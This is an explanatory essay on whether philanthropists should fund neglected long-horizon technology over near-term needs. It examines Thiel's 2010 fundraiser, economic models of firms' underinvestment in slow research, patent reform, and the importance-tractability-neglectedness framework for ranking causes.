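# Should donors fund neglected long-term technology instead of short-term needs?

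## The argument and its premises

A donor can buy bed nets that protect children from malaria this year, or pay for research into a technology that may take decades to work, if it works at all. Some donors argue that the research is the better use of the money because firms, governments and existing charities already address short-term problems, while hardly anyone funds long-horizon technology, meaning technology that produces a useful result a decade or more after the spending. Other people doubt that this gap exists, or that filling it would do more good than the nets. Much of the dispute depends on neglectedness, which means how few resources a cause (a problem or field that donors can fund) now receives from all sources.

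### The 2010 event

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and was Facebook's first outside investor, made the case publicly on 7 December 2010 at "Breakthrough Philanthropy", an evening his foundation held for wealthy technology entrepreneurs at San Francisco's Palace of Fine Arts. Some accounts place the event in November, but the Santa Fe Institute and the Foresight Institute (2010), which both presented there, give the December date. A reporter estimated roughly 200 guests in Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes*, while the Santa Fe Institute estimated about 300.

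Eight nonprofits had around five minutes each to present. The SENS Foundation wanted to reverse ageing, the Foresight Institute promoted nanotechnology, the Singularity Institute worked on making future machine intelligence safe, and the Seasteading Institute hoped to found self-governing communities on the ocean. The other four were Humanity+, Singularity University, the X Prize Foundation and the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems. Thiel's foundation offered to match guests' donations made before New Year's Day, up to $1,000 per guest per group. Based on Xconomy's count of the guests, the most it could have to match was $1.6 million.

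Thiel divided progress into two kinds. "Extensive" technologies "take things that are working and replicate them", while "intensive" ones take the best things in the world and "make them qualitatively and dramatically better". *Peter Thiel disagrees with you* (Parloff, 2014) quotes a plainer version from Thiel's later book, which calls building 100 copies of a typewriter horizontal progress and moving from a typewriter to a word processor vertical progress. Conventional giving is extensive because it brings proven remedies to more people. Patri Friedman, who ran the Seasteading Institute and spoke first, called the eight groups "woefully underfunded compared to the potential benefit they can bring to humanity". BusinessWeek (2011) reported that the head of Thiel's foundation introduced Thiel as someone who focuses on solutions to "problems other people overlook".

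Charles Conn, a senior adviser to the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, had already made much the same case, though his interests were quite different, in "Robbing the Grandchildren" (Stanford Social Innovation Review, summer 2007). Conn thought that if future generations could vote on how foundations spend their money today, they would choose differently. In 2004, two-thirds of US foundation spending went to current human health and well-being, 5 percent to the environment and 2.9 percent to science and technology. He called foundations one of the few sources of "long-term risk capital" and wanted them to spend it on climate, clean energy and ecosystems.

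Thiel and Conn even disagreed about donors who had made their fortunes in technology. Thiel told the guests that people who had grown rich through disruption should find disruptive giving attractive. Conn complained that the new technology donors were making foundations more short-sighted by introducing quarterly targets, which led staff to pick modest programmes that were sure to meet them. So someone can accept the argument without supporting floating cities or thinking highly of Silicon Valley.

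### The premises

Without the examples, it runs like this:

1. Markets pay mainly for short-term results.
2. Charities and governments attend mainly to present needs.
3. Long-horizon technology therefore goes short of money.
4. An extra dollar does more good where fewer dollars have gone.
5. Donors should therefore fund long-horizon technology.

The political theorist Rob Reich states premises 1 and 2 in a more scholarly form, also in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. A company has to show results to stay in business, and an elected official has to show them before the next election. A foundation has no customers and no voters, so it can "go long" and pay for experiments that may fail. Reich calls this the discovery argument. It concerns social policy more than technology, and foundations have a limited role in it. They try things out, and the state or the market takes over whatever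 works.

### Four meanings of "long-term"

People who make this argument use "long-term" in at least four senses, and a project can fit any one of them without fitting the others.

The premises depend on a long wait for results, because the wait puts off investors and officials. Benetech's *Breakthrough Philanthropy*, a 2010 blog post by one of the guests, allowed "a decade or two or three" to find out whether one of the eight groups had changed the world. Thiel was prepared to wait longer, saying in an interview for China Daily's *Facebook, PayPal tycoon embraces sci-fi future* (2010) that people had to work on such things "even if they take centuries".

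Reich's leading example of a foundation success is Andrew Carnegie's library programme, which contributed to more than 1,500 public libraries between 1911 and 1917. Readers could borrow books as soon as a library opened, and the benefit lasted because towns took over the running costs. The programme shows that giving can have lasting benefits, but it is poor evidence that donors will fund work whose benefits are far in the future.

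People not yet born are a separate group of beneficiaries. They include Conn's imaginary voters, and they matter a great deal to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority now. Research on ageing need not involve them, because it could help people already alive. Thiel, who was 43 at the time of the event, could still have been treated with a therapy that arrived thirty years later.

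A donor can also invest money now to give more away later, a strategy called patient philanthropy. Conn mostly disliked this, despite expressing concern for future generations. Conn thought that problems such as climate change would cost more to deal with later than to prevent now. Many American foundations pay out only the legal minimum of 5 percent of their assets a year so that they can last forever. Reich values the long horizon that an endowment allows but also doubts that the law should let foundations exist in perpetuity. Preserving an endowment does not commit a foundation to long-term projects, since it can spend each year's income on short-term needs such as soup kitchens.

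### Where the premises could fail

A manifesto from Thiel's own venture capital firm, Founders Fund, only partly supports the claim about markets. *What happened to the future?*, from around 2011, says that venture capital shifted in the late 1990s from transformational companies to "incremental problems or even fake problems", which supports premise 1. But it also attributes the industry's terrible returns to this shift, and argues that real technology companies pay their backers for decades, as Intel did. If so, investors had missed profitable investments, and the remedy is a better venture fund, which Founders Fund was offering to be.

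Sean Stannard-Stockton, an investment manager, made a related point in reply to Conn, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. The average investor held a stock for seven years in the 1950s and for eleven months by the time of Conn's essay, but the best investors make their money by taking a longer view than everyone else. Premise 1 would be false if such patient investors reliably found the promising long-term projects. The premise is strongest for technologies that would benefit the public without repaying their developers.

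Thiel's foundation later acted on a narrower claim about markets. Its Breakout Labs programme gave young companies up to $350,000 each. According to *The Thiel Foundation* (Arrillaga-Andreessen, 2017), the foundation did this because it saw little seed money for commercially unproven research. Parloff describes the aim as supporting a company until ordinary venture capitalists would invest, as they did in Modern Meadow, a maker of lab-grown leather. This funding gap lasts a few years at the start of a company's life, so someone could accept that it exists and still think that markets handle the remaining decades well enough.

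Premise 2 has several explanations, and they don't all suggest the same remedy. Thiel thought people were "incredibly biased toward the incremental", according to a local press report quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Peter Thiel Encourages Radical Philanthropy* (2010). Christine Peterson, the Foresight Institute's president, attributed the premise to feelings, saying in a newspaper interview reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Foresight presents in Thiel Foundation fundraiser* that donors to such work must give up "the emotional satisfaction of a near-term payoff". Reich describes foundations as free to take risks, which may seem to contradict the premise, but also cites veterans of large foundations who find them timid.

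Governments fit premise 2 less well. Reich concedes that they fund basic research with uncertain outcomes, and evidence that public research budgets already include large sums for distant results would seriously weaken the premise. Conn's own figures may be evidence of such spending. Conn complained that US federal spending on energy research had fallen since 1980 to $3 billion while spending on medical research had quadrupled to $28 billion, and took this as a sign that the government favoured immediate needs. But medical research can take decades to reach a patient, and it includes the SENS Foundation's work on ageing, so whether a government looks short-sighted depends partly on who classifies its spending.

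Even if premises 1 and 2 hold, establishing premise 3 requires counting the money that a given technology receives from every source. It also requires distinguishing neglected causes, which receive few resources, from underfunded ones, which receive less than would be best. Nobody can show that a cause is underfunded without some idea of what more money would achieve. Conn's 2.9 percent is at most evidence of neglect by foundations.

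Friedman's claim that the groups are "woefully underfunded" is the stronger one, and it is based on comparing their money with their potential benefit. By that standard almost everything is underfunded. Ending malaria, for example, would be worth far more than anyone spends on it. The standard ignores the odds of success and where the money would come from. Reich notes that American giving has stayed at around 2 percent of GDP for several decades, so a good part of what one nonprofit gains probably comes from what others would have received. A useful claim of underfunding has to be based on what the next dollar would achieve with these groups compared with wherever it would otherwise have gone.

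Premise 3 can also go out of date. Founders Fund described artificial intelligence as "relatively poorly funded" in its manifesto, but that is no longer true in 2026.

Premise 4 concerns marginal value, which is the good that the next dollar does, as opposed to the average good of all the dollars so far. Suppose that a town has no smoke alarms, and that putting one in every house would prevent 50 deaths over the following years. A second alarm in every house would prevent 10 more, and a third would prevent 2, a pattern economists call diminishing returns. The average is about 21 deaths prevented per round, and a donor who looked only at that average might pay for a fourth round, which would save almost nobody. The same money would do far more in the next town, where nobody owns an alarm. The ITN framework, which ranks causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness, relies on the same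 reasoning.

Neglect alone does not show that a cause deserves funding. The town's garden sheds also lack alarms, but fitting them is not urgent. Other funders may have looked at a cause and correctly judged that money would achieve little there. Thiel answered such doubts by saying that anything that has never been done before "will be seen as weird", which is true, but many bad ideas will be seen as weird too. The guest from Benetech, who arrived sceptical and found the pitches much more effective than expected, still thought that the Singularity Institute's pitch did not work at all.

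Returns can also rise before they fall. A $15 alarm is useless without its $5 battery, so the last $5 spent produces all the benefit. Similarly, a research field may produce nothing until it has a laboratory, in which case a small gift does less in a field with almost no funding than in one that can nearly afford the laboratory. Evidence that this is common, or that other funders usually stay away for good reasons, would undermine premise 4.

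Heavy spending on a problem does not prove that the next dollar will do little. The usual argument for funding long-term technology is weak on this point, because it infers that charities have met present needs from the claim that they attend to them. Two-thirds of foundation spending can go to current health and well-being while cheap ways of saving lives still lack money.

The recommendation in 5 therefore needs more than the four premises before it. Diminishing returns favour the less funded of two otherwise similar causes, but bed nets and research on ageing differ in other ways. The research must have a reasonable chance of success, and the gift must make the result arrive sooner, because it achieves nothing if the technology would have arrived at the same time without it. The Benetech guest accepted that most of Thiel's bets would probably fail and reasoned that one major success would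 justify them all. Funders call this hits-based giving, and it works only if the successes are frequent or large enough to make up for the failures. Even if all four premises were true, 5 would fail if the best near-term charities were shown to do more good per dollar than long-horizon research.

It also matters how strongly 5 is read. The China Daily report presented Thiel's appeal as a departure from simply helping the less fortunate "here and now", and contrasted it with the Gates Foundation's billions for basic health care in poor countries. The guest from Benetech took the appeal more mildly, as "not an either-or proposition", with money needed both for breakthroughs and for scaling up ideas that already work. The milder reading fits premise 4 and Thiel's remark to the audience that the world "also needs" philanthropy that looks to the future. If returns diminish, each extra dollar spent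 on long-horizon technology does a little less good than the one before, until at some point bed nets are the better buy again.

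## Why firms may underpay for long-horizon technology

Economists have argued since around 1960 that firms spend too little on research because other people receive most of the benefit. That argument applies equally to a drug that takes one year to develop and one that takes twenty. Supporting Premise 1, that markets pay mainly for short-term results, requires a reason why firms would pass over slow projects in particular.

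### Who benefits from an invention

Suppose a laboratory discovers that a metal resists high heat. Every manufacturer who uses the metal for its heat resistance benefits from the discovery, and so does a chemist who gets the idea of testing related metals. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) uses this example to show why an inventor cannot collect payment from everyone who benefits. Enforcing a patent that covered them all would require tracing every use of the discovery and every later discovery that drew on it. Economists use the term "spillover" for a benefit that goes to people who do not pay the innovator.

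Selling the knowledge directly is no easier, because a buyer cannot judge what information is worth before seeing it and has no need to pay after seeing it. Patents help by letting firms charge for an idea, but letting one more person use it costs almost nothing, so any charge keeps out people who could have benefited.

Arrow also expected firms to avoid research because it is risky. A firm can insure its factory against fire, but nobody will insure its research against failure, because the policy would give the firm much less reason to succeed. A large company can spread the risk by running many small projects at once, which Arrow considered an imperfect solution.

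Arrow thought that the shortfall would be worst in basic research, whose results are useful mainly for further research. Richard Nelson had made a similar case in 1959. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) says that basic research makes later inventions possible, often a large and unpredictable range of them. It's hard to charge for uses that nobody has thought of yet. Basic research also tends to take a long time to pay off, so this part of the theory somewhat favours long-horizon technology. But the wait doesn't cause the shortfall, since a basic experiment that took a week would be just as hard to charge for.

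The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business outside farming received about 2.2 percent of the total benefit of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004). Their share of an innovation's benefit started at 7 percent and shrank by about a fifth each year, as patents expired and competitors copied the product or made a better one. Nordhaus counted only profit above a normal return on investment and risk, so the 2.2 percent doesn't include everything a firm earns from a new product.

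The share varies a lot by industry. Weather forecasters can keep almost none of the value of a better forecasting method, because the knowledge is public. Drug companies have strong patents and do better, but even they generally capture only between 2 and 20 percent of the social value of their products, according to studies cited by Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*

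The gap was especially large for Covid vaccines. *Market design to accelerate COVID 19 vaccine supply* (2021) estimated that the capacity to produce 3 billion courses a year was worth $17.4 trillion to the world, or about $5,800 per course. Buyers paid between $6 and $40, according to a 2026 appeal to new philanthropists by the Center for Global Development (CGD). Even the highest price was less than 1 percent of the estimated value, though that value is an average and the last course was probably worth much less. Spillovers explain only part of the gap. CGD also blames governments, which buy in bulk and can bargain prices down, and political pressure to keep prices low in a crisis.

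Firms developed the first of these vaccines in under a year, so a long wait cannot explain the low payment. The theory so far gives firms no reason to prefer quick projects to slow ones. If every innovator captured 2 percent of the value created, firms would rank projects in the same order as society would but fund too few of them. A donor making up for this would fund the next project on the list, whether fast or slow. Premise 1 holds only if firms capture a smaller share of the value as the wait gets longer.

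### How a long wait reduces the firm's share

Budish and colleagues built a model in which this happens. A firm has invented something, such as a new chemical compound, and must decide whether to pay for the trials and other work needed before it can sell the product. The result depends on four quantities:

- The **patent term** is the number of years for which a patent keeps out competitors. In the United States it is 20 years from the date of filing.
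- The **commercialisation lag** is the number of years between inventing something and being able to sell it.
- The **social discount factor**, δ, is the value that society places today on $1 of benefit a year from now. If δ is 0.95, the benefit counts as 95 cents. The factor allows both for ordinary interest and for the chance that something better will replace the product.
- The firm's **excess impatience**, η, is a further reduction that the firm applies for each year of waiting. If η is 1, the firm is as patient as society. If η and δ are both 0.95, the firm counts $1 next year as about 90 cents.

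Drug companies nearly always file for a patent before trials begin, because a rival might otherwise file first or news of the compound might leak. The patent therefore runs down during the trials. A drug that takes 18 years to reach the market then has two years of protection left. The model assumes that once the patent expires, competitors copy the drug and the inventor's profits fall to zero.

A firm compares the cost of development with the profits it expects during the protected years. Society would compare the same cost with the benefits over the product's whole useful life, including the years after the patent expires. To see how far these differ, Budish and colleagues divide the firm's protected life by the product's useful life, after discounting both. If L is the commercialisation lag, P is the patent term and L is no longer than P, the ratio is:

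[(1 − δ) / (1 − ηδ)] × (η^L − η^P × δ^(P − L))

The chance that the product works affects both periods equally, so it cancels out of the ratio. If the lag is longer than the patent term, the product has no protected life and the ratio is zero.

The table uses a 20-year patent, a δ of 0.95, and lags of 3 and 18 years, the lengths of two real prostate cancer trials that Budish and colleagues describe. It also includes an imaginary patent that never expires, to show the effect of impatience alone.

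| Protection and patience | 3-year lag | 18-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 20-year patent, patient firm (η = 1) | 58% | 10% |
| Patent that never expires, impatient firm (η = 0.95) | 44% | 20% |
| 20-year patent, impatient firm (η = 0.95) | 36% | 4% |

For a patient firm, the formula reduces to 1 − δ^(P − L). The product with a 3-year lag has 17 years of protection, which gives 1 − 0.95^17, or about 58 percent. The product with an 18-year lag has two years of protection, which gives 1 − 0.95^2, or about 10 percent.

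Society also prefers to have benefits sooner. With this discount factor, a benefit that arrives in 18 years is worth about 40 percent as much as the same benefit today, and a government that funded research perfectly would take this into account. Firms' preference for quick projects is therefore a market failure only to the extent that their reward falls faster with delay than the benefit to society does.

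The two causes reinforce each other because one reduces the number of protected years and the other reduces how much the firm values each one. For the 3-year lag, the patent covers 58 percent of the product's useful life, and the impatient firm gives those years 62 percent of the weight society would, which multiplies to 36 percent. For the 18-year lag, the corresponding figures are 10 percent and 39 percent, which multiply to 4 percent.

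This can lead a firm to choose the wrong projects as well as too few. Suppose two drugs are certain to work and would each cost $400 million to bring to market. One takes 3 years and would provide $100 million of benefit a year if sold at cost. The other takes 18 years and would provide $300 million a year. Suppose also that a patent would let the firm make half of the yearly benefit in profit. After discounting, the slow drug is worth about $2.4 billion to society and the quick one about $1.7 billion. But even a perfectly patient firm would expect to make only about $116 million from the slow drug, against about $500 million from the quick one. It would develop the quick drug and abandon the slow one, because $116 million would not cover the $400 million cost.

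### How much of this applies to long-horizon technology

The model covers only the wait after an invention. If scientists spent thirty years looking for a compound that slowed ageing and then three years testing it, the patent would still cover 17 years of sales, because nobody can file a patent on a compound before finding it. The long search might put off an impatient firm, but it would not use up any of the patent term. So the patent problem is serious for vaccines and preventive drugs, which need long trials, and less relevant to a field that is still looking for something to patent.

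It is also unclear whether firms are too impatient. The usual argument is that managers try to raise the firm's short-term value at the expense of its long-term value. Budish and colleagues note that people have discussed this widely but have little evidence for or against it. Their own data on cancer trials cannot separate the effect of impatience from the effect of patents.

Tabarrok (2023), in *R&D is a Huge Externality*, argues that owners have good reason to care about distant profits, even if they plan to retire soon. When they sell the company, the price depends on what buyers expect it to earn, and in many industries those expected earnings depend heavily on research. A government official, by contrast, gains nothing from a benefit that arrives 20 years later. Tabarrok uses this difference to explain why the private sector spends $463 billion a year on research and development and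 the public sector only $138 billion.

The totals are weak evidence about long-term work, though. One reader of Tabarrok's post objected that corporate research includes things like adding another blade to a razor, and Tabarrok concedes that the argument does not explain why governments spend $50 billion on long-term basic research.

If Tabarrok is right about owners, η is close to 1. Stannard-Stockton, replying to Conn, says that patient investors would make premise 1 false. Such investors would also bring η close to 1. But the gap between 58 and 10 percent would remain, because impatience doesn't cause it. A fund willing to wait fifty years would still lose its profits once competitors copied the product. So, at least for products that are easy to copy, the patent argument defends premise 1 better than complaints about short-sighted investors do.

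### Would worthwhile research already be profitable?

A common objection to funding technology is that if more research were worth doing, firms would already be doing it. Christiano (2013), in *Altruism and profit*, reports hearing this "with striking regularity", especially after suggesting that altruists subsidise corporate research or start-ups. Christiano sympathises with the objection but thinks the arguments for it are too weak to establish it. Christiano regards the question as empirical, is uncertain about the answer, and considers it "very unwise to take profitable opportunities off the table".

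Spillovers support Christiano here. Firms turn down projects that would be unprofitable for them, and the slow drug in the example above would be unprofitable for the firm even though it is worth six times its cost. But Christiano's position also weakens the case for seeking out neglected technology. If donors can do a lot of good in a field where firms already invest, then a lack of investment is only a weak reason to fund a field.

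*Should altruists pay for profitable things*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a simple model of this. Investors fund whatever pays them best. Because each activity has diminishing returns, they end up earning the same amount on the last dollar in every activity they fund, say 5 cents a year. If investors always received a tenth of the total benefit, that last dollar would produce 50 cents a year in total benefit. An activity that attracted no investment would pay investors less than 5 cents, and so would produce less than 50 cents in total. In that case, a donor should add money to activities that investors already fund.

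In the opposite case, private profit has no relation to total benefit. Investment in an activity then means only that somebody has already taken its best opportunities, so the donor should look for activities that nobody has funded. The post concludes that the real world lies somewhere between the two cases, and that a donor can't decide whether to fund something just by knowing whether firms have invested in it.

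Budish and colleagues supply some of the missing information, because the firm's share in their model depends on the lag. A firm accepts projects until the expected profit only just covers the cost. If the firm gets a smaller share of the value of slow projects, they must be more valuable to cover their cost. If yearly profit is the same fraction of yearly benefit for slow and quick projects, the last slow project that the impatient firm in the table accepts does almost ten times as much good per dollar as the last quick one. With a patient firm, it does about six times as much. The first slow project that the firm rejects is nearly as good as the last one it accepts, and a donor could fund it.

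This is a much stronger argument for funding slow technology than the fact that few people fund it, because it concerns marginal value. But it works only if there are slow projects that firms narrowly rejected. Projects that firms rejected because they were unlikely to work, or because few people would want the product, may be far below the firms' threshold.

A donor also has to consider what other investors would have funded without the gift. If a gift pays for something that a firm was about to fund, the firm will invest in something else, and the real effect of the gift is whatever good that other investment does. This is less of a concern for a project with an 18-year lag and two years of patent protection, since few firms would have paid for it.

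### Where firms make long bets

Firms do fund long-term research when they expect to keep enough of the gains. Bell Laboratories, which belonged to the American telephone monopoly, developed the transistor. Nelson describes how a semiconductor device built there worked as an amplifier, but not in the way William Shockley's team had predicted. This led Shockley to do theoretical work that won a Nobel Prize. The monopoly ran most of the country's telephone network, so it could use a better amplifier there without having to sell the idea to anybody. Arrow accepted that a monopolist might capture more of an invention's value, but pointed out that it has less to gain, since it already makes monopoly profits from the old product.

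In *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, summarised on AcaWiki, the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg gives other reasons for firms to pay for basic research. Taking part in research can be the best way to keep up with a field, and in some markets it shows large buyers, such as governments, that the firm is competent.

A donor therefore needs to know how easily competitors could copy the technology. If they could never copy it, the end of the patent would make no difference, and a patient firm would have the same reason to wait as society does. At the other extreme, Budish and colleagues give the example of a trial of whether a particular pattern of exercise prevents heart disease. No firm would pay for it, however quickly it produced results, because nobody can stop people from exercising.

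### Correcting the bias without gifts

Governments could remove the patent problem for all slow products by starting patent terms when products go on sale. If every product had 17 years of protection from that date, a patient firm's ratio would be 58 percent for both lags. An impatient firm's ratio would stay at 36 percent for the 3-year lag and rise from 4 to 17 percent for the 18-year lag. The remaining difference between the two lags comes from impatience, which patent reform cannot change.

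American law already does some of this for drugs. Since 1984, qualifying firms have been able to extend a patent by half a year for each year of clinical trials. The extension can last up to five years, as long as the patent life left after approval does not exceed 14 years. If the whole 18-year lag consisted of trials, the firm would have seven years of protection, and a patient firm's ratio would rise from 10 to about 30 percent. A 2010 law went further for biologics, which are drugs made from living cells. It gives qualifying products 12 years without competition after approval. A patient firm's ratio for a biologic with an 18-year lag would be about 46 percent, not far below the 58 percent for a 3-year lag. The simple version of the worked example therefore overstates the bias for many American drugs.

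Longer patent protection means patients pay high prices for longer. Budish and colleagues argue that this is worth accepting particularly for products that take a long time to reach the market, because many of them would not exist otherwise and the high prices come further in the future. In their model, the best patent law would give the slowest products the longest protection after launch, whereas a fixed patent term gives them the shortest.

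Regulators can also shorten the lag by accepting an early sign that a drug works. They already approve some drugs for lowering blood pressure, without waiting to see whether patients have fewer heart attacks. This makes slow research more attractive to firms and gets drugs to patients sooner, but it helps patients only if the early sign is reliable. A drug might lower the level of a protein associated with prostate cancer without helping anyone live longer.

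Subsidies deal with both causes of the bias. In the example of the two drugs, the slow one would cost the firm $400 million and earn it $116 million, so a $284 million subsidy would be enough to bring about a drug worth more than $2 billion. Budish and colleagues find that subsidies should rise with the lag, because a slow project has to be especially valuable to come close to being profitable. A donor could provide the $284 million instead of a government, which would avoid the economic cost of raising taxes. But a government can afford to subsidise many more drugs and can recover some of the money by taxing the resulting growth. CGD wants donors to use advance market commitments, which are binding promises to buy or subsidise a product that does not yet exist, and expects governments to provide most of the money in the end.

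Patents are least suitable for basic research. Nelson assumed in 1959 that nobody could patent a scientific finding, but by 2006 inventors in the United States held patents on purified proteins and isolated genes. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that isolating naturally occurring DNA is not enough to patent it. Nelson considers patents on scientific findings harmful, because progress depends on many people trying different approaches, and the owner of a patent on an essential finding can shut the others out. Stronger patents could therefore lead firms to pay for more basic research but slow the inventions it is meant to produce. Someone has to pay for this work without owning the results, and governments already do so on a large scale. Issues in Science and Technology's *A Science Funding Contrarian* notes that private companies develop virtually all modern drugs but rely heavily on knowledge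 from publicly funded research.

Arrow concluded that the government "or some other agency not governed by profit-and-loss criteria" would have to finance research, and said that such an agency could be an institute funded by private philanthropy. He also cited the economist Charles Hitch, who thought governments were biased against risky inventions. If Hitch was right, donors would do the most good by funding risky research whose results nobody can own, and would have less reason to fund a drug whose only problem is a short patent.

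## How neglectedness becomes a ranking of causes

Knowing why firms pass over slow research doesn't tell a donor whether to fund it instead of bed nets. Donors often compare such different causes using the ITN framework, which ranks them by importance, tractability and neglectedness. The framework is popular in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its members' money and careers. How well the framework works depends largely on premise 4, that an extra dollar does more good where less has been spent.

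### From four criteria to three

In *Strategic cause selection* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained that foundations picked their causes "from the heart" and saved their careful thinking for the choice of grants. He proposed four signs of a good cause: there is a large gap between the world as it is and as it could be, the people who want the change can't get it by paying for it or pressuring a government, few other strong funders are working on the cause, and those few are getting good results.

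GiveWell already thought that basic research and other "global public goods with long time horizons" lacked paying customers and voters, so the approach suited long-horizon work from the start. Good results from existing funders are a reason to join a field that already has money, but this sign did not become one of the three factors.

According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Karnofsky developed the three-factor version around 2013, in the GiveWell project that became Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, still uses the three factors. Its *Strategic Cause Selection* says it now gives much more weight to importance and somewhat less to tractability, which its staff found hard to judge several years ahead. It will also fund a cause that isn't neglected if the cause is important enough.

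When used informally, the framework often can't rank causes. Effective Altruism Concepts notes that it can rank one cause above another only when the first scores higher on all three factors. Bed nets are more tractable than research on ageing, but research on ageing is more neglected, so the framework can't rank them until someone quantifies the factors.

### The three ratios

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out a numerical version in late 2014. The best-known statement of it is 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. 80,000 Hours advises people on how to do good with their careers. It uses "scale" for importance and "solvability" for tractability, and defines the factors like this:

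- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

When a donor multiplies the three ratios, the percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so both cancel. This leaves the good done per extra dollar, which is the marginal value of giving to the cause.

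Suppose a disease takes away 1 million years of healthy life worldwide every year, and the world spends $10 million a year fighting it. Solving 1 percent of the problem would save 10,000 healthy years. Suppose also that increasing the budget by 1 percent would solve another 0.05 percent of the problem. An extra $100,000 is a 1 percent increase, so it would save 500 healthy years, at $200 each.

Causes differ so much in size and funding that 80,000 Hours scores them on a logarithmic scale, on which two more points mean ten times as much. Adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying the original numbers, so a user can add the three scores. The table shows part of the scale. Importance scores continue up to 16, for problems such as nuclear war and pandemics.

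| Score | Importance: healthy years saved each year by solving the problem | Tractability: share solved by doubling resources | Neglectedness: current yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.01% | $100 billion |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.1% | $10 billion |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1% | $1 billion |
| 6 | 100,000 | 10% | $100 million |
| 8 | 1 million | 100% | $10 million |
| 10 | 10 million | | $1 million |
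| 12 | 100 million | | $100,000 or less |

The imaginary disease scores 8 for importance and 8 for neglectedness. If doubling the budget would solve 5 percent of the problem, its tractability score is about 5.4, for a total of 21.4. For 80,000 Hours, a total of 20 means that one extra worker saves 100 healthy years per year, so 21.4 means about 500. It counts a $10 million field as 100 workers, or $100,000 per worker, so the result matches the first calculation.

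In practice the scores are rough. *Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?* (2020) notes that 80,000 Hours gave health in poor countries a 2 for neglectedness, although yearly spending on it was about $300 billion. On the scale above, that amount should score about −1, and the three-point gap corresponds to a factor of 30 in spending. A higher score might be fair if much of the money achieves little.

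80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the totals differ by at least 4 points. Some of its scores imply that one problem is 10,000 times better to work on than another, but it doesn't believe the real differences are that large. According to *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)*, very few people try to solve the equation to get a total.

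### Logarithmic returns

As *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) explains, the formula is a definition, and it holds however returns change as a cause receives more money. But a donor who can look up a cause's budget usually knows much less about its tractability. A common shortcut is to assume that doubling the budget would achieve about the same amount whether the budget is large or small. If r is the money a cause receives and w measures how much good the cause has to offer, this assumption gives:

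value = w · ln(r)

Each doubling of r adds the same amount of good, about 0.69w. The value of the next dollar is the slope of the curve, w/r. If two causes have the same w, but one receives $10 million and the other receives $1 billion, the next dollar does 100 times as much good in the first.

In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, Kwa (2022) notes that the 80,000 Hours scales span a factor of 100 million for importance, 1 million for neglectedness and 10,000 for tractability. Kwa thinks tractability actually varies by a factor of only 100 to 1,000. If so, importance and neglectedness decide most rankings.

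The advantage also shrinks quickly as donors give more. Lead poisoning causes over 1.5 million deaths a year, and donors were spending only $10–15 million a year on it when Coefficient Giving launched a fund for it in 2024. The fund spent $42 million in its first year, more than tripling annual spending. If returns to yearly donations are logarithmic, this increase cut the value of the next dollar by more than two-thirds.

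Cotton-Barratt gives a reason to expect such returns in research. Suppose a field contains ten problems that would cost $1 million each to solve, ten that would cost $10 million each and ten that would cost $100 million each, and the hard problems are no more valuable than the easy ones. Researchers who started with the easiest would solve ten problems with the first $10 million, ten more with the next $100 million and the last ten with the next $1 billion. Each tenfold increase in spending would therefore bring roughly the same benefit.

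Returns to research can diminish roughly logarithmically even when researchers don't know which problems are easy. In one simulation in *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), researchers worked on all 100 problems in a field at once. When total spending rose from 200 units to 1,000, the value of the next unit fell to about a quarter of its earlier level, close to the fifth that logarithmic returns would predict. Cotton-Barratt also finds support for logarithmic returns in data on drug approvals and the history of research.

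Cotton-Barratt warns that the pattern may not hold near the beginning or end of a field, or where one discovery is worth far more than the rest. Many proposals for long-term technology come from new fields where researchers hope for one enormous discovery, so the pattern may not apply to them.

### What other funders may know

The 100-to-1 result assumes that the two causes have the same w, so it does not explain why one receives 100 times as much money. Other donors may have studied both causes and given in proportion to w. In that case, the $1 billion cause has a w 100 times as large, w/r is the same for both, and the donor gains nothing by choosing the neglected cause. If the $1 billion cause's w is 1,000 times as large, the next dollar does ten times as much good there.

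Well-informed donors with the same values would tend to even out the good done by the last dollar given to each cause they fund, much as investors even out the profits on their last dollars. Whenever one cause offered more good per dollar, they would move money into it until the advantage disappeared. Unfunded causes would then be the worst places to give, because no donor had found even the first dollar worth giving.

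Scoring importance and tractability is enough to allow for w only if other funders know nothing that the donor doesn't. Suppose two causes look equally good to the donor, but specialists give one far more money. The donor may have found an overlooked opportunity, or the specialists may know that the neglected cause is a poor one. Low funding is good evidence of high marginal value only when the reason for it is unrelated to the cause's merit.

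80,000 Hours accepts this. It says neglectedness is a good guide only if other people are ignoring the problem "for bad reasons", and thinks this is common because society's ways of doing good are far from efficient. A forum user called Arepo, who otherwise criticizes the framework, gives an example of this inefficiency in *Against neglectedness* (2017). Wikipedia listed 76 UK animal charities, and only four seemed to focus on factory farming.

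But most of those charities' donors may prefer dogs and donkeys to chickens. This kind of neglect is very useful to anyone who cares more about chickens, because it comes from a difference in values and isn't evidence that the work is ineffective. 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014), a research note by Paul Christiano, works out how useful it is. Suppose society funds everything it values until the last dollar does equal good everywhere, by society's own standards. Someone who cares ten times as much as society about preventing animal suffering would then count the last dollar spent on it as ten times better than the last dollar spent elsewhere.

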